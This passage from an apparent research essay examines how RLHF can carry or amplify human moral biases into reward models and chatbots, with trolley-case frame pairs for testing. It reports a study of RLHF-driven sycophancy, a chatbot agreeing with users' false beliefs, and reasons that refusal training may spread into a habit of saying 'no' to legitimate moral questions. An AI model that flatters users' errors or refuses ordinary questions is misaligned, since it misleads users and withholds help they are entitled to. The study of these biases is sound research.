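
So far the model has only reproduced the bias in its labels. Common steps in training can make the bias larger.

Majority voting is the simplest way for a bias in judgments to become a larger bias in the training labels. Suppose 60% of annotators favour an option because of a bias and 40% favour the other. If three annotators judge each pair and the developer keeps only the majority verdict, the favoured option wins about 65% of the time. It wins 68% of the time with five annotators and 98% with 101. With a large enough panel, even the modest framing effect that McDonald and colleagues found after correcting for publication bias, about 55% against 45%, would give the two wordings opposite labels almost every time.

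In theory, a reward model can learn how divided annotators are if developers keep every annotator's label, since the Bradley–Terry model can represent a 60/40 split. But *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports that reward models scored disputed pairs about as far apart as pairs that annotators agreed on, even when trained on all the individual labels.

A bias can also grow when the chatbot trains against the scores. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, consider a reward model that correctly represents a 51/49 split. A chatbot trained only to maximise its score will give the 51% answer every time. The usual penalty for drifting from the starting model softens this effect. In the ideal case, the odds of one answer over another end up as

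final odds = starting odds × exp(gap in reward / λ)

where λ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the starting model recommends each programme in the disease problem equally often. If 80% of the training cases used the lives-saved wording, the gap is 0.49. With λ = 1, the chatbot recommends the certain option 62% of the time, the same share as in the labels. With λ = 0.1, it recommends it 99% of the time. If half the cases used each wording, the gap is −0.12, and with λ = 0.1 the chatbot recommends the certain option only 23% of the time. A difference of 15 points in the labels has become one of 76 points in the recommendations.

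Always giving the more popular answer can be reasonable, since a user who asks for advice may want one recommendation rather than a random draw from public opinion. But a small bias can determine which answer is more popular. Xiao and colleagues propose a different penalty that makes the chatbot's answers match the proportions implied by the reward model. This would stop the bias from growing but leave the original 62% or 47% unchanged.

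The best evidence for this kind of growth concerns a different bias, the tendency to favour answers that agree with the user. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) proved that light optimisation makes a chatbot agree with a user's false beliefs more often if agreeing answers score higher on average than corrections. Under heavy optimisation, a few agreeing answers with extremely high scores can have the same effect even when corrections score higher on average.

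They then took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each. Public reward models scored the agreeing replies higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the questions. Generating more candidate replies and keeping the one with the highest score made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the rest. The experiment supports the claim that optimisation strengthens whatever the scores already favour. It doesn't show that annotators caused the bias towards agreement, because a reward model can also inherit biases from the language model it is built from.

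Quality control can make a bias grow too, if developers mistake a shared error for the right answer. Suppose a bias determines how 80% of annotators judge some type of case. A developer who removes annotators for contradicting the majority will remove the unbiased 20%, leaving only biased annotators. Programs that automatically treat labels as unreliable when they contradict the model, like the one Luo and colleagues propose, carry a similar risk because they depend on most labels being right.

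Annotators who work under the same conditions may also agree for reasons that have nothing to do with the answers. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that if 1,000 annotators work in groups of 200, and judgments within each group have a correlation of 0.1, they provide only as much information as about 48 independent annotators. On an evenly split question, the typical error in the share choosing each answer would be about 7 percentage points instead of 1.6. A developer who assumed independence could easily mistake one group's shared habit for a consensus. The correlation of 0.1 is an assumption, and nobody has measured it directly among RLHF annotators.

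### When a bias would wash out

Balancing the frames removes their effect if the model doesn't receive the wording and the two wordings shift people's choices equally in opposite directions. In the disease problem, an equal mixture gives 47%, close to the 46% calculated by removing the effect of wording from the formula. If one wording shifts choices more than the other, an equal mixture is still biased in that wording's direction. If the model does receive the wording, balancing the cases only trains it equally on both inconsistent answers.

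Opposing biases can also cancel out. Omission bias favours leaving the trolley alone, while wording the question in terms of saving the five favours diverting it. If the two biases were equally strong, the labels would show neither. But they would cancel only in cases that contained both. A model that had learned a penalty for acting and a bonus for the word "save" would apply only the penalty to a vaccine question that didn't mention saving anyone.

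Pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from a huge body of text, gives the reward model leanings before it receives any labels. These leanings can outweigh a small set of biased labels. As a simple illustration, suppose the model's initial leaning is an even split with the weight of 1,000 labels. If 72% of the labels it then receives favour the certain option, its estimate would be 52% after 100 labels and 70% after 10,000. More data would therefore make this model more biased, because the labels would outweigh its initial leaning.

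Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) show in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* that biases from pretraining can persist through training on preference data. They asked reward models to score every possible one-word answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A model built on Google's Gemma scored versions of "Love" highest, while one built on Meta's Llama scored "Freedom" highest, although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data. When Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models, they needed about 100,000 preference pairs or more to largely remove the difference between those built on Gemma and those built on Llama. Models built on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from both after 100,000 pairs.

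Shapira and colleagues also point out that optimisation has almost no effect on a tendency that the starting model almost never shows, but this depends on how hard the developer optimises. Suppose the starting model recommends the certain option only 1% of the time and the reward gap is again 0.49. The figure rises to 1.6% with λ = 1, but to 57% with λ = 0.1.

Strong leanings from pretraining protect against biased labels only if those leanings don't contain the same bias. A language model learns them from text by people who presumably had many of the same biases as the annotators.

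## Do models trained on people's judgments show the same biases?

Some models show the same biases as people, but researchers have rarely been able to show that people's judgments were the cause. A model can pick up a bias from its labels, from the text used in pretraining, or from another part of its training. To trace a bias to the labels, researchers would have to find it in people, find it in a model trained on those people's judgments, and show that the same model doesn't have it when trained on different labels. Most studies have taken only one or two of these steps.

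### Models fitted directly to moral verdicts

In an early example, the ETHICS dataset's utilitarianism task, Hendrycks and colleagues trained language models on pairs of short scenarios that workers had ranked by pleasantness. Each model learned to give the more pleasant scenario in a pair a higher score. A reward model learns in much the same way, except that it scores the quality of an answer.

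The resulting utility model scored a half-full cup at 0.2 and a half-empty cup at −1.7, although both cups hold the same amount. If we treat these as Bradley–Terry scores, the gap of 1.9 implies that about 87% of people would find the half-full cup more pleasant.

This looks like valence framing learned from people, but it could have other causes. In 2003 the psychologists Craig McKenzie and Jonathan Nelson found that speakers are more likely to call a cup half empty if it used to be full. So someone with a half-empty cup has probably lost some of the drink, and may be less happy than someone whose cup is filling up. English speakers also use "half empty" as shorthand for pessimism, and that usage would have been in a language model's pretraining data, before it was trained on any rankings. To choose between these explanations, we would need the workers' own ranking of the two cups and the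 scores of a model not trained on their rankings.

The utility model also scored winning $100,000 above winning $101,000. That mistake can't have come from people's judgments, because hardly anyone would rather win the smaller sum. Hendrycks and colleagues kept only pairs on which the workers largely agreed, so the training data may have contained little information about small differences. The scores alone don't show that the cup result reflects a human bias and the prize result a machine's error, and we can identify the machine's error only because we already know that people prefer more money.

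Many of the training examples in ETHICS are contrast pairs, two scenarios that differ by a few words but deserve different verdicts. For example, a customer who gets too much change knowingly leaves with it in one scenario and returns it at once in the other. These pairs test whether a model changes its verdict when it should, so a model can do well on them and still fail on frame pairs, where the verdict should stay the same. Training on contrast pairs might even make a model more sensitive to framing, since it learns that a small change of wording often reverses the verdict.

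Jiang and colleagues made a far larger attempt with Delphi, a model they trained on 1.7 million everyday judgments. On examples held back from training, its verdicts matched the crowdworkers' labels 92.8% of the time. GPT-3 scored 60.2% and GPT-4 scored 79.5%, but neither had seen any examples of the task. Delphi also handled small changes in context. It called killing a bear wrong, killing a bear to save a child okay, and killing a bear to please a child wrong.

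High accuracy of this kind is no evidence that a model is unbiased. The test examples came from the same collection as the training examples, and similar annotators labelled both, so a model gains accuracy by reproducing whatever biases the annotators share. If a shared bias made 5% of the labels wrong, a model that matched every label would score 100%, while a model that was right about everything would score 95%.

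It is also unclear how much of Delphi's morality came from the annotators. Trained on 0.1% of the examples, or about 1,700 judgments, it reached 86.9% accuracy, and the rest added about six percentage points. Jiang and colleagues had built Delphi on a language model with extensive training in common-sense reasoning, and those 1,700 judgments may mostly have taught it how to express what it had already absorbed. In that case, some of its biases probably came from the earlier training too.

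Jiang and colleagues acknowledge pervasive biases in Delphi and a limited awareness of cultures other than the one it learned from. Other failures are harder to attribute to people's moral views. After the Allen Institute for AI put Delphi online in October 2021, users found that they could reverse its verdicts by adding something pleasant to the question. For example, it approved of genocide if it made everybody happy. The annotators surely didn't believe this. More likely, making people happy usually goes with approval in everyday cases, and the model applied this association where no annotator would.

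Zeerak Talat and co-authors audited Delphi in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (2022) and criticised the whole project of automating moral judgment. They recommended that machine ethics researchers focus on technology that is in use now or soon will be, and on transparency, democratic values and accountability. Unbiased labels would not resolve this criticism, because the model would still give moral verdicts for which nobody was accountable.

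In their 2025 account of the project, Jiang and colleagues describe Delphi as a system for predicting the moral judgments of American participants, and say that they do not necessarily endorse those judgments. They also recommend combining such a model with explicit principles that correct shared prejudices, and report two experiments with such hybrids. Describing Delphi as a predictor answers part of the criticism, because a prediction that most American crowdworkers would call an act wrong can be accurate even if the crowdworkers are biased. But Jiang and colleagues also recommend using Delphi as a component of other AI systems, and a system that acts on Delphi's predictions treats them as correct moral judgments.

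### People and chatbots on the same dilemmas

Most people who ask AI for moral advice use chatbots, which are trained on much more than moral verdicts. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) make the most direct comparison of chatbots with people in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*. They ran four studies, asking language models either to advise someone facing a dilemma or to answer as a person would.

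In the first study, 285 people from a representative American sample and several models responded to 22 dilemmas. The models were GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and the chat version of Llama 3.1 (Dolan, 2025, *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*). Thirteen of the dilemmas set the greater good against a moral rule, on subjects such as whistleblowing and medically assisted suicide. The other nine were collective action problems, such as whether to save water in a drought, where self-interest conflicts with the good of the group.

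In the moral dilemmas, the models favoured inaction more strongly than people did. Dolan reports that they preferred inaction whether or not acting meant breaking a rule. A preference for moral rules can't explain this, because a model that only followed rules would act whenever a rule required it. It could explain the result if every dilemma resembled the footbridge case, where the rule against killing also requires the agent to do nothing.

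In the collective action problems, the models were more altruistic than people, but some of this was probably omission bias too. According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it required only inaction.

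The extended Bradley–Terry formula gives a rough estimate of how much each tendency contributed. Let g be the models' preference for the altruistic option and b their push towards inaction. The 99.25% corresponds to g + b = 4.89 and the 50% to g − b = 0, so the two tendencies are equally strong, at about 2.4 each. Without any push towards inaction, the models would have chosen the altruistic option about 92% of the time, which is still much more often than people do. As before, this assumes that the push is equally strong whether the altruistic option is to act or to do nothing.

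### Saying "no" to both questions

In the second study, Cheung and colleagues gave 474 people and the models several logically equivalent versions of each dilemma. They also found a yes–no bias, a tendency to favour the word "no" (or "yes") whatever action it stands for.

404 Media illustrates the bias with someone who is on an important call when a roommate has a serious problem. We can ask whether to leave the meeting and help, or whether to stay in the meeting rather than help. The same decision requires opposite answers to these questions, so the pair of answers shows what kind of tendency is at work:

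| Tendency | "Do you leave to help?" | "Do you stay rather than help?" |
|---|---|---|
| Favours helping | Yes | No |
| Favours staying | No | Yes |
| Favours the word "no" | No | No |
| Favours the word "yes" | Yes | Yes |

Someone with omission bias would tend to stay, because staying requires no action. A test that asked only the first question could not distinguish omission bias from a habit of saying "no". Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model says "no" to the first question 80% of the time and to the second 50% of the time. It then recommends staying 80% of the time under the first wording and 50% under the second. The average, 65%, shows a moderate preference for staying, and the 30-point gap shows a yes–no bias.

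The preference for staying on the call might reflect a belief that the call matters more than the roommate. A tester can check this by switching which option requires action. In the new version, the call hasn't started and the roommate is already explaining the problem, so joining the call requires action. A model with omission bias should recommend staying with the roommate, while a model that values the call more should recommend joining it.

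In the second study, the models again showed omission bias, and most also tended to answer "no". An earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, names GPT-4o as the exception. The human participants did not flip their decisions in this way.

The third study tested 491 people on everyday dilemmas adapted from posts on the Reddit forum that also supplied the longer scenarios in ETHICS. 404 Media reports that the average difference between "yes" and "no" was 4.6 percentage points for people and between 9.8 and 33.7 points for the four models, so the wording affected the models about two to seven times as much as it affected people.

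Cheung and colleagues describe the yes–no bias as absent in people, and 4.6 points is small. Dolan adds that the participants in this study showed no strong omission bias either, although the models did. This is a little surprising because people have shown omission bias in many other experiments, but the average effect there was moderate and the results varied. So a chatbot's omission bias may exaggerate a human tendency in some sets of dilemmas and have no human counterpart in others.

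These models date from 2024, but newer ones have similar problems. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) found at least one bias connected with the form of the answer in all 23 configurations of ten frontier models. *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) measured apparent omission bias in 6% to 55% of scenarios, depending on the model.

Even more trivial changes can affect a model's moral answers. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models responded differently when the options were labeled "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2". They concluded that earlier findings about language models' moral judgments could not be upheld, because the way researchers had presented the options had distorted the results. People's framing effects usually depend on the meaning of the words, as with "saved"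 and "killed". A label such as "(A)" has no moral meaning, so this sensitivity probably comes more from how language models process text than from anything they learned from people about morality.

Other comparisons do find human patterns in models. *A moral Turing test* reports that two old versions of GPT-3.5 distinguished, as people do, between impersonal dilemmas, such as the switch case, and personal ones, such as the footbridge case. The paper calls this a framing effect. But many philosophers think pushing a man differs from diverting a trolley in morally important ways, so the models may have picked up a human value rather than a human error.

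*The Greatest Good Benchmark* (2025) tested 15 models with questions adapted from a psychological scale of utilitarian attitudes. It found consistent moral preferences that differed significantly from those of both the general population and moral theorists. Training on human text and feedback evidently doesn't reproduce average human opinion, with or without its biases.

### Did the models learn these biases from people?

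In their fourth study, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1: one that had only been pretrained, one that Meta had tuned for use as a chatbot, and Centaur, which cognitive scientists had made by fine-tuning a pretrained Llama model on more than 10 million human decisions from 160 psychology experiments. Only the chatbot version showed strong omission and yes–no biases. Cheung and colleagues therefore think that both biases probably arise when developers fine-tune a model to be a chatbot.

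This fits poorly with the simplest account of how models inherit bias, in which people have a bias, their writing and choices contain it, and a model trained on either copies it. The pretrained model had learned from an enormous amount of human writing, and Centaur had also learned from human choices, but neither showed these biases strongly. The human participants had no yes–no bias of comparable size for the models to copy.

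Centaur's result shows that training on human choices does not always produce omission bias, but it is weak evidence about training on moral judgments. If Centaur had predicted people's answers to the moral dilemmas perfectly, it would have shown as much omission bias as they did, so its lack of bias may mean that it predicts moral judgments badly. Most of its training data came from tasks such as gambling, learning and memory, which have little to do with harming one person to help others. *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* also argues that the model may be accurate for reasons largely unrelated to human psychology. And since Centaur began as a pretrained model without strong biases, further training may have left it as it was.

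The pretrained model poses a similar difficulty. Pretraining teaches a model to continue a text, and it may give "yes" and "no" nearly equal probability when asked a moral question. It would then show little bias because it barely favored either answer. Suppose it says "no" 52% of the time, a gap of 4 points between the two answers. If chat tuning made the model more decisive by multiplying the log-odds of each answer by ten, it would say "no" 69% of the time, a gap of 38 points. Chat tuning would then have magnified a slight leaning the pretrained model already had.

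A slight human bias could grow in the same way. If the 4.6-point difference in people means that they say "no" 52.3% of the time, multiplying the log-odds by ten would widen it to about 43 points, which is more than Cheung and colleagues observed in any of the four models. Their results therefore rule out that models copied a large yes–no bias from people, but training may have enlarged a small one. This is uncertain because annotators mostly compare replies, and nobody knows whether they favour replies that say "no" by even a few points.

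Chat tuning also consists of many steps, so comparing the model before and after tuning cannot show which step caused the biases. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta, 2024) describes repeated rounds of training that used human comparisons, answers written by models, and examples meant to make the chatbot safe. Any of these could have introduced the biases.

Training in refusal is one plausible source of the bias. Developers teach chatbots to turn down dangerous requests, and a refusal is both a "no" and a decision not to act. A chatbot trained to refuse help with a robbery might also answer "no" when a user asks whether to report a colleague's fraud. The bias would then come from applying a good rule too widely, even if the annotators had judged every robbery correctly.

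Annotators could also contribute by preferring cautious advice. An annotator who would report the fraud might still dislike a chatbot that tells a stranger to do it, since the chatbot has little information about the situation and won't suffer the consequences. To find out what annotators teach a chatbot, researchers would therefore have to study how annotators react to advice as well as what they would do themselves in the same dilemmas.

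Human feedback can also fail to remove a bias that none of the annotators has. A chatbot might advise one person not to leave the meeting and another not to stay, with a thoughtful reply each time. An annotator who sees only one of these replies can rightly rate it highly. Ordinary preference pairs would not reveal the contradiction, because they compare two replies to the same question. Maier told Dolan that collecting people's evaluations of replies is not enough to detect or avoid such biases, and that developers need systematic tests for inconsistency like those psychologists use.

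Cheung and colleagues suggest, in a passage that 404 Media quotes, that the intuitions of laypeople and developers can be a bad guide to moral AI. Their fourth study supports the narrower conclusion that training these chatbots partly on people's approval of individual replies did not make the chatbots' moral advice consistent. The study did not examine annotators' labels, so whether the approval itself was biased remains unknown.

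### Biases in existing reward models

A reward model reflects the annotators' judgments more directly than the finished chatbot does, and researchers can test what it rewards by giving it replies to score. Several groups have done this, but they have mostly looked for biases other than framing and omission.

In the best-controlled of these studies, Christian and colleagues compared reward models built on different language models, such as Llama and Gemma. Besides the contrast between "Freedom" and "Love", they found more generally that models built on Llama tended to favour words connected with agency, such as achievement and independence, while those built on Gemma favoured words connected with communion, such as friendship and care. The pattern persisted when the preference data and the training method were identical, so the annotators cannot have caused the difference. Anyone who finds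 omission bias in a reward model should therefore check whether the underlying language model had the same leaning before it was trained on any preference pairs.

*Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) compares reward models' scores on controversial subjects with the views of different demographic groups. It finds that the scores match several groups' views poorly and that the models sometimes reward harmful stereotypes. Instructing a model to represent a particular group was not enough to solve the problem. This matters when annotators are supposed to represent the public, but a poor match with one group does not show that anyone judged wrongly. The annotators might have belonged mainly to other groups, or the underlying language model might have had these leanings from the start.

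An earlier study by Christian and co-authors, *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025), used ten publicly available reward models to score every item in their vocabularies as a one-word answer to questions about values, such as what the greatest thing ever is. The study found that the scores depended on how the question was framed, in ways that resemble human cognitive biases. It also found that the models overrated common words and represented high-scoring words differently from low-scoring ones.

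The framing result is the closest thing so far to a human framing effect in a reward model. But the two wordings of the disease problem describe the same outcomes, while asking for the greatest thing and asking for the worst thing are different questions. A perfect model would probably rank "love" high for the greatest thing and low for the worst, but it would not simply reverse its whole ranking, because a meaningless fragment of a word is a bad answer to both questions.

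The difference between high-scoring and low-scoring words also doesn't establish negativity bias. A model might spread its scores more widely at the bottom because there are more ways for a one-word answer to be bad. Its training data might also include more bad replies, since safety training involves collecting many of them.

Christian and co-authors also found biases against certain identity groups, which they suggest may be a side effect of training for harmlessness. If annotators consistently and rightly reject replies that insult a minority, a reward model may learn to associate any mention of that minority with rejection, and give even harmless mentions low scores. As with Delphi's verdict on genocide, a model can produce a judgment that the people who labelled its data would find offensive.

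A human bias might also explain the finding about common words. People tend to like things more when they have met them often, which psychologists call the mere-exposure effect, so annotators might prefer familiar words. But language models also handle common words differently from rare ones because they have seen them more often in training. We can't separate these causes using a finished reward model's scores.

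### The experiments still missing

Training two otherwise identical reward models, one on biased moral judgments and one on debiased ones, would settle the main question, but nobody appears to have published that experiment. Both models would have to start from the same language model and learn from the same number of labels about the same cases. For the disease problem, one might learn from people who had read only the lives-lost wording, and the other from people who had read each wording equally often. If the models then gave different scores to cases outside their training data, the difference would come from the labels. Christian and colleagues kept the labels the same and changed the language model. Cheung and colleagues compared a chatbot with its untuned version, so much more than the labels differed.

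Without such an experiment, the claim that reward models inherit biases from ordinary people's moral judgments remains an inference. Nobody has observed a bias passing from a particular set of moral labels into a particular reward model, and the yes–no bias shows that a chatbot can acquire a strong bias that its annotators did not obviously have.

There is even less evidence about negativity bias. Alberto Acerbi and Joseph Stubbersfield showed in 2023 that when GPT-3 summarises a story and then summarises its own summary, negative details survive better than positive ones, much as they do when people retell stories. The study directly measured a negativity bias in what a language model retells, but it doesn't show that the model gives a wrong more weight than an equally large good when it judges an act. Nobody seems to have measured that weighting directly in reward models.

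Part of the difficulty is that only the differences between a reward model's scores are meaningful. The position of zero is arbitrary, so scores of −5 for a cruel reply and 3 for a kind one don't show that cruelty counts for more than kindness. A tester therefore needs to score a neutral reply too, and compare how far the score falls from there when the reply contains something bad with how far it rises when the reply contains something equally good. If the neutral reply scored 1, the fall would be 6 and the rise 2.

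People would also have to decide in advance which good and bad features are equally large. Matching them by ratings could hide part of the bias, as it could in Guglielmo and Malle's pairs of deeds. A tester could avoid this by using benefits and harms that have a natural unit, such as money. For example, two otherwise identical replies might differ only in whether they save or cost the user $100.

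A larger response to the loss would not prove that the reward model had learned negativity bias from its annotators, because the mix of training examples could also cause it. Anthropic's early workers deliberately provoked its chatbot into harmful replies, so their comparisons would have included many degrees of harm and perhaps few acts of exceptional kindness. To test whether the annotators were responsible, researchers would have to ask them to judge the same three replies and check whether the loss affected their choices as strongly as it affected the model's scores.

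## How can trolley cases be used to test a reward model?

A tester can change one detail of a trolley case, keep the rest fixed, and see whether a reward model's scores change. The basic tool is the frame pair, two versions of one case that differ only in presentation. If saving the five scores higher in one version and letting them die scores higher in the other, the difference in presentation caused the reversal.

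Most published tests of this kind examine chat models, but testers can adapt them for reward models, which are easier to test in one respect. A reward model gives each answer a score, and the gap between two scores shows how strongly it favours one answer over the other, whereas a chat model has to answer the same question many times to show how often it says "yes".

### Scoring both answers

The procedure has six steps:

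1. Describe a case in which one course of action saves more people than the other, and write a question about it with two possible answers.
2. Give the reward model the question with each answer in turn, and record both scores.
3. Subtract the score of the answer that lets more people die from the score of the answer that saves them. The result is the margin for saving.
4. Change one feature of the presentation, score both answers again, and compare the margins.
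5. Repeat this for many cases and average the differences.
6. Put the same questions to people and compare their answers with the margins.

The subtraction matters because a reward model might give low scores to everything written about killing, so a low score for one answer would not show which answer the model rates higher.

The two answers should differ only in their verdict. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) notes that reward models often give long answers high scores whether or not they are helpful. If one answer is a full sentence and the other is a single word, the difference in their scores may mostly reflect length. Using "yes" and "no" as the answers avoids this, but reward models usually score very different kinds of replies. A careful tester would also use short pieces of advice that mention the same considerations but end with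 opposite recommendations.

Harmless rewording can change the scores too. *reWordBench* (2025) altered the items in a standard benchmark for reward models and found large drops in accuracy, even when the changes were natural. Some alterations barely affected accuracy but changed the scores drastically. A tester therefore needs several neutral paraphrases of each question. If paraphrasing typically moves a margin by 0.3, a difference of 0.2 between two frames is little evidence that the framing matters. Christian and colleagues used paraphrases when they compared reward models built on different language models. They asked about the "best thing in the world" as well as the "greatest thing ever", and varied how they requested a one-word reply.

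More paraphrases can't make up for too few cases. Suppose the effect of a frame varies from case to case with a standard deviation of 1. The average over 25 cases would have a 95% interval of about ±0.4, and the average over 400 cases about ±0.1. Huang ran 1.35 million trials on chat models but used only 20 dilemmas, and calculated the uncertainty from the number of dilemmas. The extra trials made the result for each dilemma more precise but didn't show how the models would respond to new ones.

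### What to change

Before looking at any scores, the tester should write down which changes to a trolley case should move the margin and which should not. This is necessary because, as *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026) explains, different answers to two paraphrases are not evidence of failure if a reader could fairly take the paraphrases to mean different things.

| Feature | Example of a change | Should the margin for saving change? |
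|---|---|---|
| Answer word | "Yes" means saving the five, or "no" does | No |
| Description of outcomes | The question mentions the five saved or the one killed | No |
| Order | The text describes the five first or the one first | No |
| Labels | The options are "Case 1" and "Case 2", or "(A)" and "(B)" | No |
| Irrelevant traits | The one person has a different name or hair colour | No |
| Acting or not acting | Saving the five requires an action, or happens unless someone acts | Disputed |
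| Numbers | Five people are in danger, or fifty | Yes, it should rise |
| Consent | The one person has agreed to die for the others | Yes, it should rise |

The last two rows guard against a reward model that passes by giving the same margin for every trolley case. Its scores would be perfectly consistent across frames, but only because it ignored the cases. A control in which the side track is empty is also worth adding. If the scores don't clearly favour diverting the trolley there, the test may be at fault, and the harder cases can't be interpreted.

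Testing traits takes more thought than the table suggests, because some traits may be morally relevant. *Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (Aggarwal, Gorti and colleagues, 2026) starts with a purely numerical trolley case, then introduces age, responsibility for the danger, race and gender, wealth, and historical injustice in separate tiers. It also includes 50 cases that set someone described as a criminal against someone who is not. Hair colour is plainly irrelevant to who should live, but many people think it matters whether someone caused the danger, so a margin that changes with responsibility may reflect a value. A tester who is unsure should report the change without calling it a bias.

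Asking about killing rather than saving could shrink or widen the gap between two answers' scores because the question sounds grim, even if the reward model still favours the same outcome. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) found that reward models separated high-scoring words more sharply than low-scoring ones. They also separated pleasant words more sharply than unpleasant ones when the question was positive, and did the reverse when it was negative. A change in which answer scores higher is therefore better evidence of a framing effect than a change in the size of the gap.

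### A worked example

Suppose a runaway trolley is heading for five people. A railway worker at the lever can divert it to a side track, where it will kill one person. In the first situation, the worker will divert the trolley only if you say so. In the second, the worker will divert it unless you object. The possible outcomes are the same, but saving the five requires you to speak in the first situation and to keep quiet in the second.

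We can ask two opposite questions about each situation. The margins here are invented:

| Situation | Question | Answer that saves the five | Margin for saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| The worker waits for your word | Should you tell the worker to divert the trolley? | Yes | −0.7 |
| The worker waits for your word | Should you stay silent? | No | 0.1 |
| The worker is about to divert it | Should you stay silent? | Yes | 0.9 |
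| The worker is about to divert it | Should you tell the worker to stop? | No | 1.7 |

The four margins average 0.5, which is the preference for saving the five. Action and inaction each save them in half the questions, and so do the answers "yes" and "no", so any bias toward one of these cancels out of the average.

The push towards inaction is half the difference between the average margins in the two situations, because it raises the margin in one and lowers it by the same amount in the other. The margins average 1.3 when silence saves the five and −0.3 when speaking does, a difference of 1.6, so the push is 0.8. Similarly, the margins average 0.9 when "no" saves the five and 0.1 when "yes" does, so the push towards "no" is 0.4.

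These three numbers are enough to calculate every value in the table. For example, in the top row both effects count against saving, so the value is 0.5 − 0.8 − 0.4 = −0.7.

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the balanced margin of 0.5 means that about 62% of annotators would choose the answer that saves the five. The question in the top row has a margin of −0.7, which corresponds to about 33%. Most people would test a reward model with that question alone, and they might conclude that the model penalises sacrificing one person for five, or that it gives no weight to the number of people saved.

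The calculation assumes that each push has the same strength everywhere. Having four margins and only three estimates allows one check of this assumption. Changing the saving answer from "yes" to "no" raises the margin by 0.8 in both situations. If it raised the margin by 0.2 in one and 1.4 in the other, the average push would still be 0.4, but 0.4 would not describe either situation well.

The push of 0.4 towards "no" is an error on any moral view, since the word itself has no moral importance. The push of 0.8 towards inaction is an error only if doing harm is no worse than allowing it, or if it is worse but not by enough to justify a push that large.

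### OMIT

OMIT, a benchmark that Lee and colleagues published in 2026, contains 218 frame pairs about action and inaction. In one pair, you have hit a deer with your car, and you are with a friend who knows how to kill it humanely. In the action frame, the friend waits for your instruction, and the question is whether you will give it. In the omission frame, the friend is about to kill the deer, and the question is whether you will stop them. Answering "no" leaves the deer suffering in the first frame and ends its suffering in the second.

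The frame pairs come from 680 morally ambiguous dilemmas in MoralChoice, an existing collection. Lee and colleagues had a language model rewrite them under rules that anyone writing such pairs could use. Both frames must contain the same people and the same two outcomes. In the omission frame, the other person must be ready to act but must not yet have done anything irreversible. That person can't be the decision-maker's boss or commander, because the decision-maker might then refuse to interfere out of obedience. Some cases don't need another person. For example, in a case about repaying a debt to a relative, the decision-maker has not started the payment in one frame, while in the other they have scheduled a bank transfer that will go through unless cancelled.

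They then looked for cases where moral theories lead to different answers. A second language model answered each pair five times, reasoning in turn as a utilitarian, a Kantian, a virtue ethicist, a care ethicist and a contractualist. They kept a case in the benchmark only if at least one of these simulated philosophers favoured one outcome in both frames and another favoured the opposite outcome in both.

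A chat model's two answers place each case in one of three groups. "No" to both questions counts towards the omission-bias rate, "yes" to both towards the action-bias rate, and one of each towards the frame-consistent rate, because the model then favours the same outcome both times. The three rates add up to 1. Lee and colleagues tested eight chat models, including these four:

| Model | Omission-bias rate | Action-bias rate | Frame-consistent rate |
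|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.55 | 0.01 | 0.44 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.45 | 0.02 | 0.53 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.84 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.06 | 0.23 | 0.71 |

Gemini 2.0 Flash has the lowest omission-bias rate but is less consistent than Llama-3.1-70B, because it often recommends intervening regardless of how the case is set up. Anyone who compared only omission-bias rates would wrongly choose Gemini as the more reliable model. In the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, the larger model had the lower omission-bias rate, though each family had only one pair of sizes to compare.

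These rates come from unusually difficult cases. The eight models averaged about 0.30 on the selected cases, but about 0.17 on a random sample from all 657 usable pairs. The selection method evidently finds cases in which models tend to choose inaction, so OMIT is good for comparing models but a poor guide to how often the problem arises in ordinary use.

A more serious limitation of OMIT is that it can't distinguish a habit of saying "no" from omission bias, because "no" means doing nothing in both of its questions. In the worked example, these questions correspond to the top and bottom rows of the margin table. "No" scores higher in both, so the case would count as omission bias. Half the difference between those margins is 1.2, the sum of the 0.8 for inaction and the 0.4 for "no". If we instead ask "Should you stay silent?" in both situations, the higher-scoring answers are "no" and then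 "yes". Both save the five, so the same reward model would count as consistent.

To adapt OMIT, a tester would add the opposite question to every frame, making 872 questions, and have the reward model score both answers to each. The tester could still report OMIT's three rates by treating the higher-scoring answer as the model's choice. The report should also include the gap between the two scores, since a gap of 0.01 and a gap of 3 count the same toward a rate.

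### Separating the parts of a yes–no bias

Even the tendency to answer "no" can have several causes. In the prompt "Do you approve? Answer yes or no", "yes" is a particular word, the option printed first, and a way of agreeing with what the question proposes. A chat model could prefer "yes" for any of these reasons.

Huang separated models' biases towards "yes", towards the option printed first, and towards agreeing with the question by varying each independently. He asked both whether models approved of an action and whether they opposed it, printed "yes" both before and after "no", and replaced the words with neutral labels such as A and B. He reported each bias on a scale from −1 to 1, where 1 is the largest possible bias in that direction.

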